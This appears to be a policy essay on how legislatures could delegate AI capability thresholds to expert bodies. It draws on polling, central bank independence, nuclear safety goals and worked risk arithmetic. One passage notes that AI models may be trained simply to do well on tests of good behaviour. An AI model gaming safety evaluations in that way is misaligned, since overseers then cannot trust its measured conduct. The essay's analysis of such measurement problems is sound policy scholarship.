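Several pollsters have asked whether people would accept trade-offs for AI safety. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall describe a Gallup survey in which adults chose between keeping the rules that protect safety and personal data, even if AI then developed "more slowly", and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer rules. Adults chose the rules by 80% to 9%.

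Voters still favor caution when polls mention foreign competition. In a Fox News poll of registered voters, reported by Balara (2025), eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), based on a February survey of 1,741 registered voters, also found that voters would accept losing America's lead in AI.

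These results are encouraging for anyone who wants strict limits, but the price in them is vague. "More slowly" could mean a week or a decade. The 80% in Gallup's survey may include one person who would wait a month for a better medical assistant and another who would give it up altogether. The two would draw the line in very different places. A more useful question would name the delay and what people would lose by it, and say how much safer they would be in return. (How much risk people should tolerate is a separate value choice.)

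The parties also differ more over goals that a capability line could hinder. Ortutay and Sanders report that Republicans are more likely than Democrats to think it highly important that AI policy help the economy grow and help the country compete with China. So a Republican and a Democrat may agree that AI should stay under human control and still disagree about whether to hold back a particular model.

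The best evidence on how well public support for AI regulation stands up to counterarguments comes from an organization that campaigns for regulation. Pollsters for the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gave 1,007 likely voters the arguments against regulation, then made them choose between two policies at a time.

| Choice offered | More popular option | Less popular option |
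|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | Standards, 78% | No regulation, 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful systems | Standards, 66% | Ban, 21% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | Temporary ban, 63% | No regulation, 17% |

Voters evidently want some limits on AI but would rather not stop it altogether, which leaves a very wide range of policies in between. A written counterargument is also much milder than a real campaign, in which companies could tell patients that a regulator was keeping a treatment from them.

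Opinion is also changing too fast to be considered settled. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier and 27% in 2024. Navigator found that the share of people who want more regulation rose six points in less than a year. Both changes favor caution, so they don't suggest that support for safeguards is about to collapse. But voters are not thinking about AI very much. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues that people said they cared about.

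### Whether people accept decisions by experts

People who agree on the goal might still object to unelected experts pursuing it. On AI, however, Navigator Research found that Americans most trust independent experts, from outside both government and the industry, to regulate the technology. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked who should determine the development of very advanced systems. International scientific organizations came first, followed by national regulators, independent scientific organizations and AI companies.

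The public trusts politicians much less. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would handle it better than the other.

Poll answers depend heavily on the alternatives offered, though. Gold's poll, commissioned for a group founded by the former congressional candidate Alex Bores, found that voters in both parties wanted the American public to decide the future of AI instead of Silicon Valley billionaires, an alternative few people would choose. The Fox News poll found little agreement on who should regulate AI, even though most voters wanted caution.

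*Parliament, People or Technocrats?* (Beiser-McGrath, Huber and colleagues, 2022) reports survey experiments on subjects other than AI in Germany, Switzerland and the United States. Whether people wanted to take a decision away from parliament, and whom they wanted to give it to, depended on whose views were close to their own. People who favor experts on AI may therefore do so because they expect them to be strict. Their support could fall if the experts approved a model that frightened them.

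In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues compared how much a decision's procedure and its result affect people's willingness to accept it. Getting the result they wanted mattered much more. If this holds for AI, even a well-designed body should expect anger when it blocks a popular product. Trust measured before the body's first hard decision is a poor guide to trust afterwards, which is one more reason to ask people early what they would give up for the goal.

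### Citizens' assemblies on AI

A deliberative assembly is a better way than an ordinary poll to check whether public support for a goal lasts after people debate it. Organizers recruit a cross-section of the public, give them balanced material, let them question experts, and record what they think after discussing the goal with each other. Respondents to an ordinary poll have little information and a few seconds to think.

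The largest early example came in 2023, when researchers at Stanford University and Meta brought together about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. Participants tended to become more positive about AI as they deliberated, which suggests that the anxious views in today's polls could change. However, a forum about chatbots, organized with a company that makes them, may not be a good guide to opinion on biological weapons.

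Belgium held a smaller panel in early 2024, while it chaired the meetings of EU ministers. Sixty randomly selected people met over three weekends and wrote recommendations for EU policy on AI. They showed that people without technical training can give considered advice on AI, but their discussion was broad, and neither they nor the participants in the Stanford forum had to choose a capability line. A future assembly could compare a strict line with a loose one, hear from vaccine researchers and biosecurity experts, and say which line its members would accept. If Democrats and Republicans reached similar conclusions, legislators would have much better evidence of agreement than any current poll provides.

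### Disagreement among leaders

American leaders are further apart on AI than American voters. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful AI models to share their safety test results with the government. This was a fairly modest policy, but Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

In September 2026, as the heads of leading AI companies called for regulation and a slower pace, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, notes that this was the third time in three days that Trump had rejected calls for safety rules. In the same post, Trump added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which implies that restraint would mean giving up a great deal.

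The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, whose signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, went much further. It called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would not end until scientists broadly agreed that such AI was safe and the public strongly supported building it. Public agreement is a condition here too, but for going ahead with development.

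The split does not simply follow party lines. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants a pause until a new cabinet agency is in place, while John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, wants an office with power to block a model's release. The administration is also divided. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the three companies originally wanted a standards body with federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

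Congress could therefore claim broad public support for testing dangerous models and for stopping one that would clearly help someone commit mass murder, but it could not yet say that the public agrees on a specific threshold for stopping a model, or that the next president would keep that threshold.

In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation of frontier AI models. Those that had not signed included the United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI development, as well as Britain, France, Japan and India (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The full text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), proposes exploring an institution that could bring states together "when capability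 thresholds are crossed", but does not specify any thresholds.

France then published its own appeal in November, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which lists three areas of consensus: predictable regulation, quick results on issues such as incident reporting, and rigorous evaluation. Two governments could agree on all three, run the same test on the same model, and still disagree about whether to release it.

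## Keeping value choices with elected politicians

A value choice is one that evidence alone cannot settle, such as how much risk to accept. Under Tucker's fifth criterion, insulated bodies should not make big value choices or big choices about who wins and who loses. Tucker gives tax and social security as examples of what not to delegate. An economist can estimate what a higher state pension would cost, but has no special knowledge of how much workers owe the retired.

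Taken literally, the rule would forbid almost all delegation, because nearly every decision helps some people at the expense of others. A regulator that lets a water company charge more makes households poorer and the company's owners richer. Van 't Klooster, reviewing Tucker's book, interprets the rule more mildly, as allowing an insulated body to make decisions that have winners and losers as long as its mandate settles how to make them. He doubts that a central bank's mandate could ever do so.

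### The choices central banks make

After Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, the pound fell and the Bank of England expected inflation to rise above its 2% target. It could raise interest rates to bring inflation down, or accept higher inflation for a while. *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* (van 't Klooster, 2020) recounts that the Bank decided against raising rates because it thought higher rates would put 250,000 people out of work. That may well have been the right decision, but the Bank had to judge for itself how many jobs a quicker return to the target was worth.

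Since the 2008 financial crisis, central banks have also made choices with more obvious winners, such as quantitative easing, which means creating money to buy bonds. The Bank of England's researchers estimated that this made the poorest tenth of British households about £3,000 wealthier on average, and the richest tenth about £350,000 wealthier. The gains were similar as a percentage of what each group already owned, so whether the policy increased inequality depends on whether pounds or percentages matter more, which is also a value choice.

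The European Central Bank also bought company bonds, which makes borrowing cheaper for the companies that issue them. According to van 't Klooster, its purchases included bonds from oil and gas companies, German carmakers and the airline Ryanair, but none from sustainable energy producers.

The philosopher Peter Dietsch argued in 2020 that monetary policy affects the distribution of income and wealth so much that applying Tucker's rule strictly would end central bank independence. Anyone who wants to keep both the rule and that independence has to loosen the rule or show that somebody else is responsible for these effects.

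### Tucker's answer

Tucker holds that elected governments are ultimately responsible for distribution. A central bank pursues the goal in its mandate, and if the government dislikes who gains, it can change taxes and benefits. Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, made the same argument in a December 2016 speech.

Tucker would also leave central bankers fewer choices. If they must buy private bonds, they should buy from as many sectors as possible and select individual bonds by formula. If they want to use their powers in a way that neither the public nor legislators had considered, they should consult elected politicians first, which Tucker thinks the European Central Bank failed to do.

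He also argues that independence protects one value choice from the government of the day. Inflation works like a tax on people who hold money, and a government that controlled the money supply could impose this tax without asking the legislature.

Positive Money, which campaigns for monetary reform, objects that the gains from the Bank of England's policies were too large for taxes and benefits to offset. It estimates that the richest fifth of households gained about £314,000 each. Britain has some 27 million households, so the total for that fifth is roughly £1.7 trillion, or about two years of government spending at the time. A government would not need to recover all of this to make the result fairer, but the objection is serious.

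Timing is also a problem. Tucker himself told a UK parliamentary committee that in early 2009 there was "not remotely time for fiscal policy". Politicians can choose to compensate the losers from an emergency decision later, but only after the central bank has decided who loses.

Tucker's answer makes the central bank's choices fewer and smaller, but buying by formula still involves some. A central bank that buys bonds in proportion to the market will buy more from industries that already borrow heavily, and van 't Klooster notes that these tend to emit the most carbon.

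### Whether politicians may delegate the choice itself

Van 't Klooster would loosen the rule. He starts from the economist Paul Samuelson, who told Congress in 1964 that a truly independent central bank could never have a place in American life. Van 't Klooster calls the underlying idea "Samuelson's principle", which holds that elected governments must be able to review and reverse experts' political choices.

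He objects that the principle would rule out independent competition authorities and environmental commissions as well as central banks. More importantly, it would restrict democracy. If most voters want experts to set interest rates and elect a government that promises this, Samuelson's principle would forbid the government from keeping its promise.

Van 't Klooster therefore lets governments delegate political choices if doing so serves their own aims. The government must weigh how much better the experts' decisions will be against the control it gives up, meaning the policies it would have pursued and no longer can. It must also defend the result to voters. Van 't Klooster thinks today's central banks fail this test. Their newer tools can favor particular companies or countries, so governments lose more control than they used to, and central bankers have no special skill in choosing whom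 to favor.

Because an insulated body outlasts the government that created it, each new government would have to be able to look at the question again.

Tucker and van 't Klooster disagree about what a legislature may delegate, but both want it to make that decision deliberately. In *Central Banks* (2025), van 't Klooster adds that legislatures should also argue about where the boundary between technical and political choices lies. Neither view supports a body making a value choice just because the people who wrote its mandate didn't notice it.

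Under van 't Klooster's test, a legislature could even let an AI body decide how much risk of mass death is tolerable, but the legislature would have to explain to voters why experts would choose better than their representatives.

### Why experts have no special claim to choose

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought nobody could give such an explanation for nuclear weapons. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture drawn from his book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, Dahl (1985) chose this subject because it seemed to offer the strongest case for rule by experts. Few subjects are as technical, and none has worse consequences.

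The decisions that matter most in nuclear policy are moral ones, such as whether to risk a nuclear war in order to deter one, which targets are permissible, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. Dahl saw no reason to think that the people who made nuclear policy were especially good at answering these questions. Years of specializing might even have made them less sensitive to the moral issues.

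Their technical judgment was not perfect either. American planners put several warheads on each missile, the Soviet Union predictably did the same, and arms control became harder. The Pentagon later suggested that both sides return to single warheads. As late as 1982, the warning center of the North American air defense command had no reliable emergency power.

Dahl then asks the reader to compare two strategies. One has a good chance of preventing nuclear war forever, but if war comes, nearly all Americans die. The other is much less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of them. Suppose the chance of war is 10% under the first strategy and 40% under the second (these percentages are not Dahl's). Expected deaths are then about 10% of the population under either strategy. However much they know about missiles, someone who wants above all to avoid the end of the country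 will choose the second strategy, while someone who wants the best chance of peace will choose the first.

Experts are not especially consistent about risk. Dahl cites an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a disease is expected to kill 600 people. One program would certainly save 200 of them, while the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain option. When the experimenters described the same programs in different but logically equivalent words, most people switched, and sophisticated respondents switched as often as naive ones.

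Dahl was mainly attacking guardianship, in which a wise elite rules permanently and the people can get their power back only by revolution. Delegating to a technical body is less extreme, because a legislature can take power back from a body it created. Still, the argument shows that expertise gives nobody a better claim than the voters to decide how much risk to accept, which leaves the government van 't Klooster describes with little to tell them. It does not show that politicians choose well, since they are no less susceptible to changes of wording than experts are.

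### How sure is sure enough

Letting experts settle the facts may not leave every value choice to politicians, because establishing facts can involve values too. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, points out that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it. That depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison should demand more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects.

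Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that level of certainty was enough.

The people testing an AI model face a smaller version of this problem. Suppose novices who used the model did somewhat better on a laboratory task than those who didn't, but the difference could be luck. The testers can report a danger now and risk holding back a harmless model, or wait for a clearer result and risk letting a dangerous one through, but they can't determine from their data which mistake is worse.

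Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses, rather than accept or reject them, and let other people decide what to do. In his example, the probability that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus might be high enough to vaccinate monkeys but too low to vaccinate children, and the laboratory evidence does not show who will get the vaccine. Similarly, an AI model with a given chance of helping an attacker might be acceptable if only ten vetted laboratories can use it but unacceptable if anyone can download it for free.

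Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has already accepted that the evidence is good enough for that figure. The philosopher Heather Douglas took the argument further, and *Inductive Risk* quotes her view that scientists should weigh the consequences of error and "set burdens of proof accordingly". One of her examples is a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, in which different pathologists counted different numbers of tumors in the same slides of rat livers. A pathologist reading a borderline slide has to risk either a false alarm or a missed cancer.

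Experts therefore cannot keep values out of their work completely. Jeffrey's division is still worth aiming for, because choosing between 2% and 3% as the best estimate involves a much smaller value judgment than deciding whether a 2% risk is too high.

### How far values can move a capability line

A simple rule for an AI body would be to block a model when the expected harm from releasing it is greater than the cost of delay:

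*block if probability of catastrophe × harm > cost of delay*

The highest acceptable probability of catastrophe is then the cost of delay divided by the harm. Suppose delaying a model costs $20 billion in lost sales and slower research, and a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of economic damage. The body should then block any model with more than a 0.2% chance of causing one.

Suppose the catastrophe would also kill 100 million people, and the body values each death at $10 million, roughly the figure US agencies use to assess safety rules. The deaths alone come to $1,000 trillion, and the line falls to 0.002%. If the body counts only American deaths, and Americans die in proportion to their 4% share of the world's population, the line is between 0.002% and the earlier figure.

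| Harm that counts | Value of the harm | Line |
|---|---|---|
| Economic damage only | $10 trillion | 0.2% |
| American deaths only | $40 trillion | 0.05% |
| Deaths worldwide | $1,000 trillion | 0.002% |

The evidence about the model is the same in every row, but the probability at which an official would block it varies by a factor of 100. If testers put the probability at 0.01%, an official who counts deaths worldwide will block the model and the other two will release it, even though none of them has made a scientific mistake.

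The cost of delay also depends on value choices. If the model would have sped up a drug that saves 10,000 lives, valuing those lives at the same $10 million each adds $100 billion to the cost. The worldwide risk threshold then rises from 0.002% to 0.012%, so the model with a 0.01% risk becomes acceptable.

Blocking a model may also prevent only part of the danger. If a foreign company is about to release something similar, delay might remove only a tenth of the risk, which would raise each line tenfold. Experts can reasonably estimate that fraction, since it is mostly a matter of fact.

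The rule also treats a 1% chance of 100 million deaths as equal to a 10% chance of 10 million. Dahl's two strategies show why reasonable people might reject that.

### Dividing the work

A legislature could keep the value choices by specifying in law which harm counts, what probability of it is tolerable, and who bears the cost of staying below that probability. The experts would estimate whether a particular capability raises a model's probability of causing that harm above the limit.

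For example, a law might forbid companies from adding more than a 0.01% chance per year of an attack that kills over 10,000 people anywhere in the world, and make developers pay for safeguards and delays without compensation. The technical body would then work out whether a model that can correct a novice's laboratory mistakes exceeds that limit. If new research showed that such help matters less than people had thought, the body could change the capability threshold without a change in the law, but it could not raise the risk limit to 0.1%.

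Tucker similarly proposes that elected politicians decide, or at least approve, how resilient the banking system must be, and that regulators work out what each bank has to do.

Legislators could instead tell a body to restrict models that give novices "substantial" help with weapons, and leave the rest to its judgment. A capability threshold like this can contain an unstated level of acceptable risk, as Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) note in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, even though it sounds more technical than a probability of mass death.

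A legislature that wants to limit the total risk of catastrophe has to cap the total, because risk accumulates across models even when each one meets a per-model limit. For example, if companies release ten models a year, each with a 0.2% risk of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years is about 18%.

### Where the division breaks down

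A legal limit on risk may not settle a decision when experts disagree widely about the risk. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong record on other questions put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. If the legal limit were 1%, the body's decision would depend on which group it listened to.

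How a body combines estimates can matter just as much. Suppose the limit is 0.01% and five experts give a model these chances of causing a catastrophe: 0.0001%, 0.001%, 0.005%, 0.02% and 1%. The body should allow the model if it uses the median, 0.005%, but block it if it uses the average, which is about 0.2%, or twenty times the limit. The average is that high almost entirely because of the expert who estimated 1%, who may be wrong or may have noticed something the others missed.

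The legislature can settle part of this in advance by deciding who has the burden of proof. It could require the developer to show that the risk is below the limit, or the body to show that it is above. With estimates this far apart, that choice may matter more than the limit itself. Raman and colleagues sensibly recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety to allow for uncertainty, but the size of that margin is another value choice.

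Legislators may also refuse to set a numerical limit on risk. A politician who votes to accept a 0.01% chance of mass death can expect opponents to use that vote in advertisements. Demanding that AI be "safe" and blaming the experts later is politically safer. The technical body would then have to choose a limit itself, because no capable model has zero risk. Legislators who will not state a probability could at least approve or reject one that the body proposes in public.

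Some choices will be unforeseen. A model might be too dangerous to release by the law's standards but also the best tool for stopping an epidemic that has already begun. Van 't Klooster argues that trying to settle every such case in advance through legislation would defeat the purpose of delegating. Tucker's advice to consult politicians works if there are weeks to decide, but if there are only hours, the law needs a default, such as keeping the model restricted to a few laboratories until elected politicians have decided.

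### Who experts think should set the limit

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union announced that they intended to define such thresholds too. Both groups said they would take advice from a range of trusted actors, which leaves open who would make the final decision.

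Raman and colleagues favor setting thresholds through deliberation among many groups, and decline to draw the red lines themselves. They consulted people from universities, companies, civil society and government at two workshops in late 2024, and offer their recommendations as a starting point for developers and regulators.

The group's drafts show how much it matters who takes part. The version published in November 2024 covered only dangerous capabilities that people could misuse, much like the companies' own policies. Within three months, after hearing from the workshops and following changes in European policy, the group added harms such as large-scale discrimination and economic disruption. It did so because it had changed its mind about which harms should count, not because anyone had discovered a new fact about biological weapons.

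Wide consultation helps find harms that a few specialists would overlook. A biosecurity researcher, a civil rights group and an AI company can each explain how a limit would affect the people they know best. But voters elected none of them, so a legislature that likes the limit they recommend should still vote on it.

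## Writing a clear mandate and an objective that can be checked

Once a legislature has chosen a limit on risk, it has to write that limit into the body's mandate. Under Tucker's first design precept, the mandate also states the body's purpose, powers and boundaries, and ranks its objectives. The precept also requires that outsiders be able to monitor those objectives, so they need a measure they can check.

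The Bank of England's mandate for interest rates is clear and can be checked. Its purpose is to keep the value of money stable. The first objective is 2% inflation, and the second is to support the government's policies on growth and employment as far as the first allows. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee can set interest rates but cannot change the target. Inflation is measured by the consumer price index, which a separate public body, the Office for National Statistics, publishes every month.

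### The inflation target and the open letter

The Bank of England Act 1998 requires the Treasury to define price stability at least once every 12 months. The Chancellor, Britain's finance minister John Healey, did this in a letter to the Bank's governor in October 2026. Financial News' *Healey confirms 2% inflation target for MPC* (2026) reports that the 2% target applies at all times and is symmetric, so inflation of 1% is as much a miss as inflation of 3%.

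If inflation is more than one percentage point from the target, the governor must write the Chancellor an open letter explaining why inflation moved. HM Treasury (2024) also requires the letter to cover what the committee is doing about it, how long inflation should take to return to 2%, and how the committee weighed inflation against lost output. If inflation is still more than a point away three months later, the governor writes again.

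The governor sent one of these letters in April 2026, after inflation reached 3.3%. The Chancellor's reply, HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2026), repeated the Bank's forecast that inflation would fall to 3.1% in the second quarter and return to 3.3% in the third, because the Iran war had raised energy costs. Anyone could compare that forecast with what happened next. Inflation was 3.1% in August, so the governor had to write another letter in September.

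The Bank cannot easily hide a missed target, because it does not control the target, the statistic or whether a letter is due, but people can still argue about the cause. After inflation rose in 2021, the Bank could point to the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Making an independent Bank of England work better* (2023) accepted that these explained part of the rise, but also blamed policy errors and inadequate forecasting models. In a regular survey on how well the Bank was controlling inflation, the share of people satisfied minus the share dissatisfied had once exceeded 50 percentage points, but was minus 21 by August 2023.

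The Bank can miss its target without having failed, because its mandate allows it to tolerate a temporary miss if correcting it at once would do too much damage to output. A long run without misses does not prove that the Bank is skilled. In 1998 the economist Charlie Bean estimated that inflation would be more than a percentage point from target 40% to 60% of the time, yet the first letter came only after ten years, according to Financial News' *Bank of England tells MPs annual remit setting is atypical* (2026). The Bank may have been better than Bean expected, or the world economy may have been unusually calm.

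Even the inflation figure depends on a choice about what to count. *Inflation composition and monetary stabilization* (2026), a Bank of England working paper, calls every inflation index "an aggregation rule". A pensioner who spends a lot on heating faces a different inflation rate from a commuter who spends a lot on trains, and statisticians have to combine the two. In 2003 the government replaced a 2.5% target on one index with a 2% target on another. The choice was legitimate because the government made it publicly and in advance. If the Bank could choose an index after seeing the results, the target would barely constrain it.

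The Bank of England told MPs that a yearly mandate is unusual. In many other countries, the central bank sets the target itself or agrees it with the government, and reviews happen perhaps every five years. In Britain, elected politicians set the goal, but they also get a chance every year to weaken it, though they would have to do so in a public letter.

### What happens when objectives multiply

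The Bank's other responsibilities are harder to check. Parliament gave it new duties after the 2008 financial crisis, and governments have since added matters that its committees must consider. For example, the part of the Bank that supervises individual banks must keep them sound and protect insurance policyholders. It must also promote competition, help Britain's financial industry compete abroad, and take account of the country's target for carbon emissions.

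The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee found that this growth makes it harder for the Bank to put its main objectives first, draws it into the government's wider policies, and makes conflicts between objectives more likely. It advised the Treasury to shorten the list.

The Treasury has continued to set the Bank several aims at once. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)* (2026) told the Bank's committee for financial stability to support growth and competitiveness, as well as its main task of keeping the financial system stable. It also asked the committee to improve access to home ownership "without prejudicing financial stability". Suppose the committee lets banks lend more to buyers with modest incomes. More people can buy homes, but more of them will struggle to repay if they lose their jobs. The committee could cite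 home ownership to defend looser lending, or stability to defend stricter lending.

Ranking the objectives helps only if the first one is clear enough for people to tell when it is at risk. Price stability has a 2% target, so people can see when the committee is giving up some of it for growth. Financial stability has no such figure, so although the committee knows that stability comes first, its mandate does not specify how much extra risk would count as harming it.

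An AI body told to protect the public, encourage innovation and keep the country ahead of its rivals would have the same problem, because almost every decision about a powerful model would advance one of those aims and set back another.

### How nuclear regulators turned a social goal into a number

Statisticians can measure inflation every month, but serious reactor accidents are so rare that a regulator cannot judge safety by counting them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, addressed this in a 1986 policy statement that set the goal that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life or health of individual members of the public. To quantify "significant", the commission said that the risk of a reactor accident promptly killing someone who lives nearby should be no more than 0.1% of that person's risk of dying in all other accidents, such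 as car crashes and falls. A similar goal covers deaths from cancer.

The commission's staff put the average American's risk of dying in an accident at about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal allows 5 in 10 million. Nobody can observe a risk that small. The commission therefore came to use core damage frequency, which is how often engineers expect a reactor's fuel to overheat badly enough to damage the core. The working limit is once in 10,000 years of operation.

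Dividing one figure by the other shows what connects them:

*5 in 10 million ÷ 1 in 10,000 = 1 in 200*

A reactor at the working limit meets the goal for prompt deaths if no more than 1 in 200 core damage accidents would kill a given neighbor. That is plausible because reactors have containment buildings and people can evacuate. For instance, 1 in 10 such accidents might release a lot of radiation early, and 1 in 20 of those releases might kill that neighbor.

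Engineers estimate core damage frequency from the failure rates of a reactor's parts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which split a catastrophe into smaller failures and combined their probabilities. Suppose a plant loses outside power once every 20 years. It has two backup generators, each of which fails 1 time in 50, and the core melts if both fail. If the failures are independent, the core melts once in 50,000 years, well within the limit. But if whatever stops one generator always stops the other, it melts once in 1,000 years, ten times more often than the limit allows. In 2011 a tsunami flooded the backup generators at Fukushima in Japan, and three cores melted.

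The estimates are therefore very uncertain. A 1978 review concluded that the 1975 study had understated its margins of error, and the commission withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979. The world's power reactors have now run for a total of about 20,000 years, and the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted five cores, or one for every 4,000 years of operation. This rate is only roughly comparable with the American limit, because American regulators would not have licensed Chernobyl's design and one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. There have been too few accidents to show whether American reactors meet the limit.

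The goals also leave out some of the harm. Radiation from Fukushima caused no prompt deaths among nearby residents, but more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. The commission itself chose the 0.1% figure. Congress had told it only to ensure "adequate protection", so appointed officials made a value choice that elected politicians should have made or at least approved.

Despite these faults, the numbers make disagreement more productive, because a critic can argue that 0.1% is too high without disputing the engineering, or dispute the generators while accepting the 0.1%.

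### Three layers for AI

A mandate for AI could use the same approach, with three layers. The first is a tolerable probability of harm, which the legislature sets. The second is a risk model of how a capability leads to that harm and how likely each step is. The third is a test of the capability.

| Layer | Nuclear safety | AI and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable harm | 0.1% of other accident risks | An added 0.01% chance per year of an attack killing over 10,000 people |
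| Risk model | How failures combine to melt a core and kill neighbors | How many people try, and how often they complete each step |
| Test | Failure rates of pumps and generators | How well novices do a harmless stand-in task with the model's help |

Each layer leaves something out. For example, the limit in the table is meant to capture "keep people safe", but it doesn't cover an attack that kills 9,000 people or the fear and disruption that a failed attack might cause.

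The risk model then needs numbers that nobody knows well. Suppose 50 people a year try to make a weapon, each must complete four steps, and each step succeeds 3% of the time without AI. If the steps are independent, the chance of a successful attack in a year is about 0.004%:

*50 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.03 ≈ 0.00004*

If an AI model doubles the chance of success at one step, the total doubles. If it doubles the chance at all four steps, the total rises sixteenfold to about 0.065%, which puts the model far over the legal limit. In this example, a model reaches the capability line when it raises the chance of success at every step from 3% to slightly more than 4%.

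These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If 500 people try each year instead of 50, every total is ten times higher. The steps are also probably not independent, since someone skilled enough to finish the first is more likely to finish the second. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about AI models, which tend to improve at several steps of an attack at once. Most current risk models leave out these dependencies because the number of possible connections grows quickly, from ten pairs with five variables to 45 with ten.

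A risk model also covers only the attacks its builders thought of. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop of 22 experts, who suggested that many current methods therefore give a lower bound on the total risk. This is a serious problem for a capability line, because the body needs to know that the risk is below the limit, which a lower bound cannot show.

Finally, a test has to detect the capability. A trial would need roughly 5,000 novices using the AI model and another 5,000 working without it to reliably distinguish a 3% success rate from a 4% one. No regulator could do this for every new model. It would have to use a smaller trial that detects only large effects, or a set of exam questions that is cheap to run but much less like real laboratory work.

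A capability line can therefore be wrong even if every test result is correct. Nuclear engineers have similar gaps in their models, but they have decades of records on how often pumps and generators fail. Researchers have no comparable record of people trying to make weapons with AI, and as AI use spreads, it will become harder to find out how well attackers would do without it.

### Published lines and the state of measurement

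Most published capability lines leave out the first two layers. For example, AI companies promise safeguards when a model would give someone "meaningful uplift" toward a biological weapon. Jackson and colleagues think such phrases identify the right danger but are too vague to enforce consistently.

Some laws define the harm more precisely. California's Senate Bill 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans, defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. But the law sets no maximum probability of causing one, so a developer can comply with it without deciding how much risk is too much.

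A precise rule can miss the danger it was written to prevent. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that could take over AI research and improve itself. The researchers were split on whether governments should set red lines for this. One said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger that motivated it. A law against "self-improvement" is hard to apply, because even software that makes other programs run faster could count. It would be easy to apply a law against models that score above 80% on a programming exam, but a model could score above 80% and still be no good at research.

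Other interviewees doubted that anyone could verify compliance, and five clearly preferred that companies report their activities. The sample was small and not random (157 other researchers declined or did not take part), so it is weak evidence of how common each view is. Still, the objection about verification is sound, and it also applies to biological weapons. Reporting would help a regulator notice danger, but a mandate still has to specify when the regulator must act on it.

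Measurement was still weak in late 2026. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes the science of whether humans might lose control of AI as "nascent", with no settled methods. Companies publish scores on tests of good behavior, but training may simply have taught their models to do well on those tests. Cotra also worries that people are discussing who should audit AI companies before the companies make standardized claims that an auditor could check. *Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) also calls for better measurement tools.

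Cyberattacks are easier to study than biological attacks because testers can let a model attack a simulated network and see how far it gets, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. A body could reasonably start with precise lines for hacking and broader ones for loss of control, as long as its mandate does not present both as equally reliable.

### Training compute as a measure

Legislators have sometimes avoided the problem of testing a model by counting the calculations used to train it (its training compute). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's now-revoked 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and California's law uses the same figure to decide which developers it covers.

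Compute is fairly easy to check. A common estimate is six times the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable values) times the number of pieces of text in its training data. By this estimate, a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion pieces of text takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which is above the European figure and below the American one. Developers know the number before training begins, and an inspector can compare it with their chips and electricity bills.

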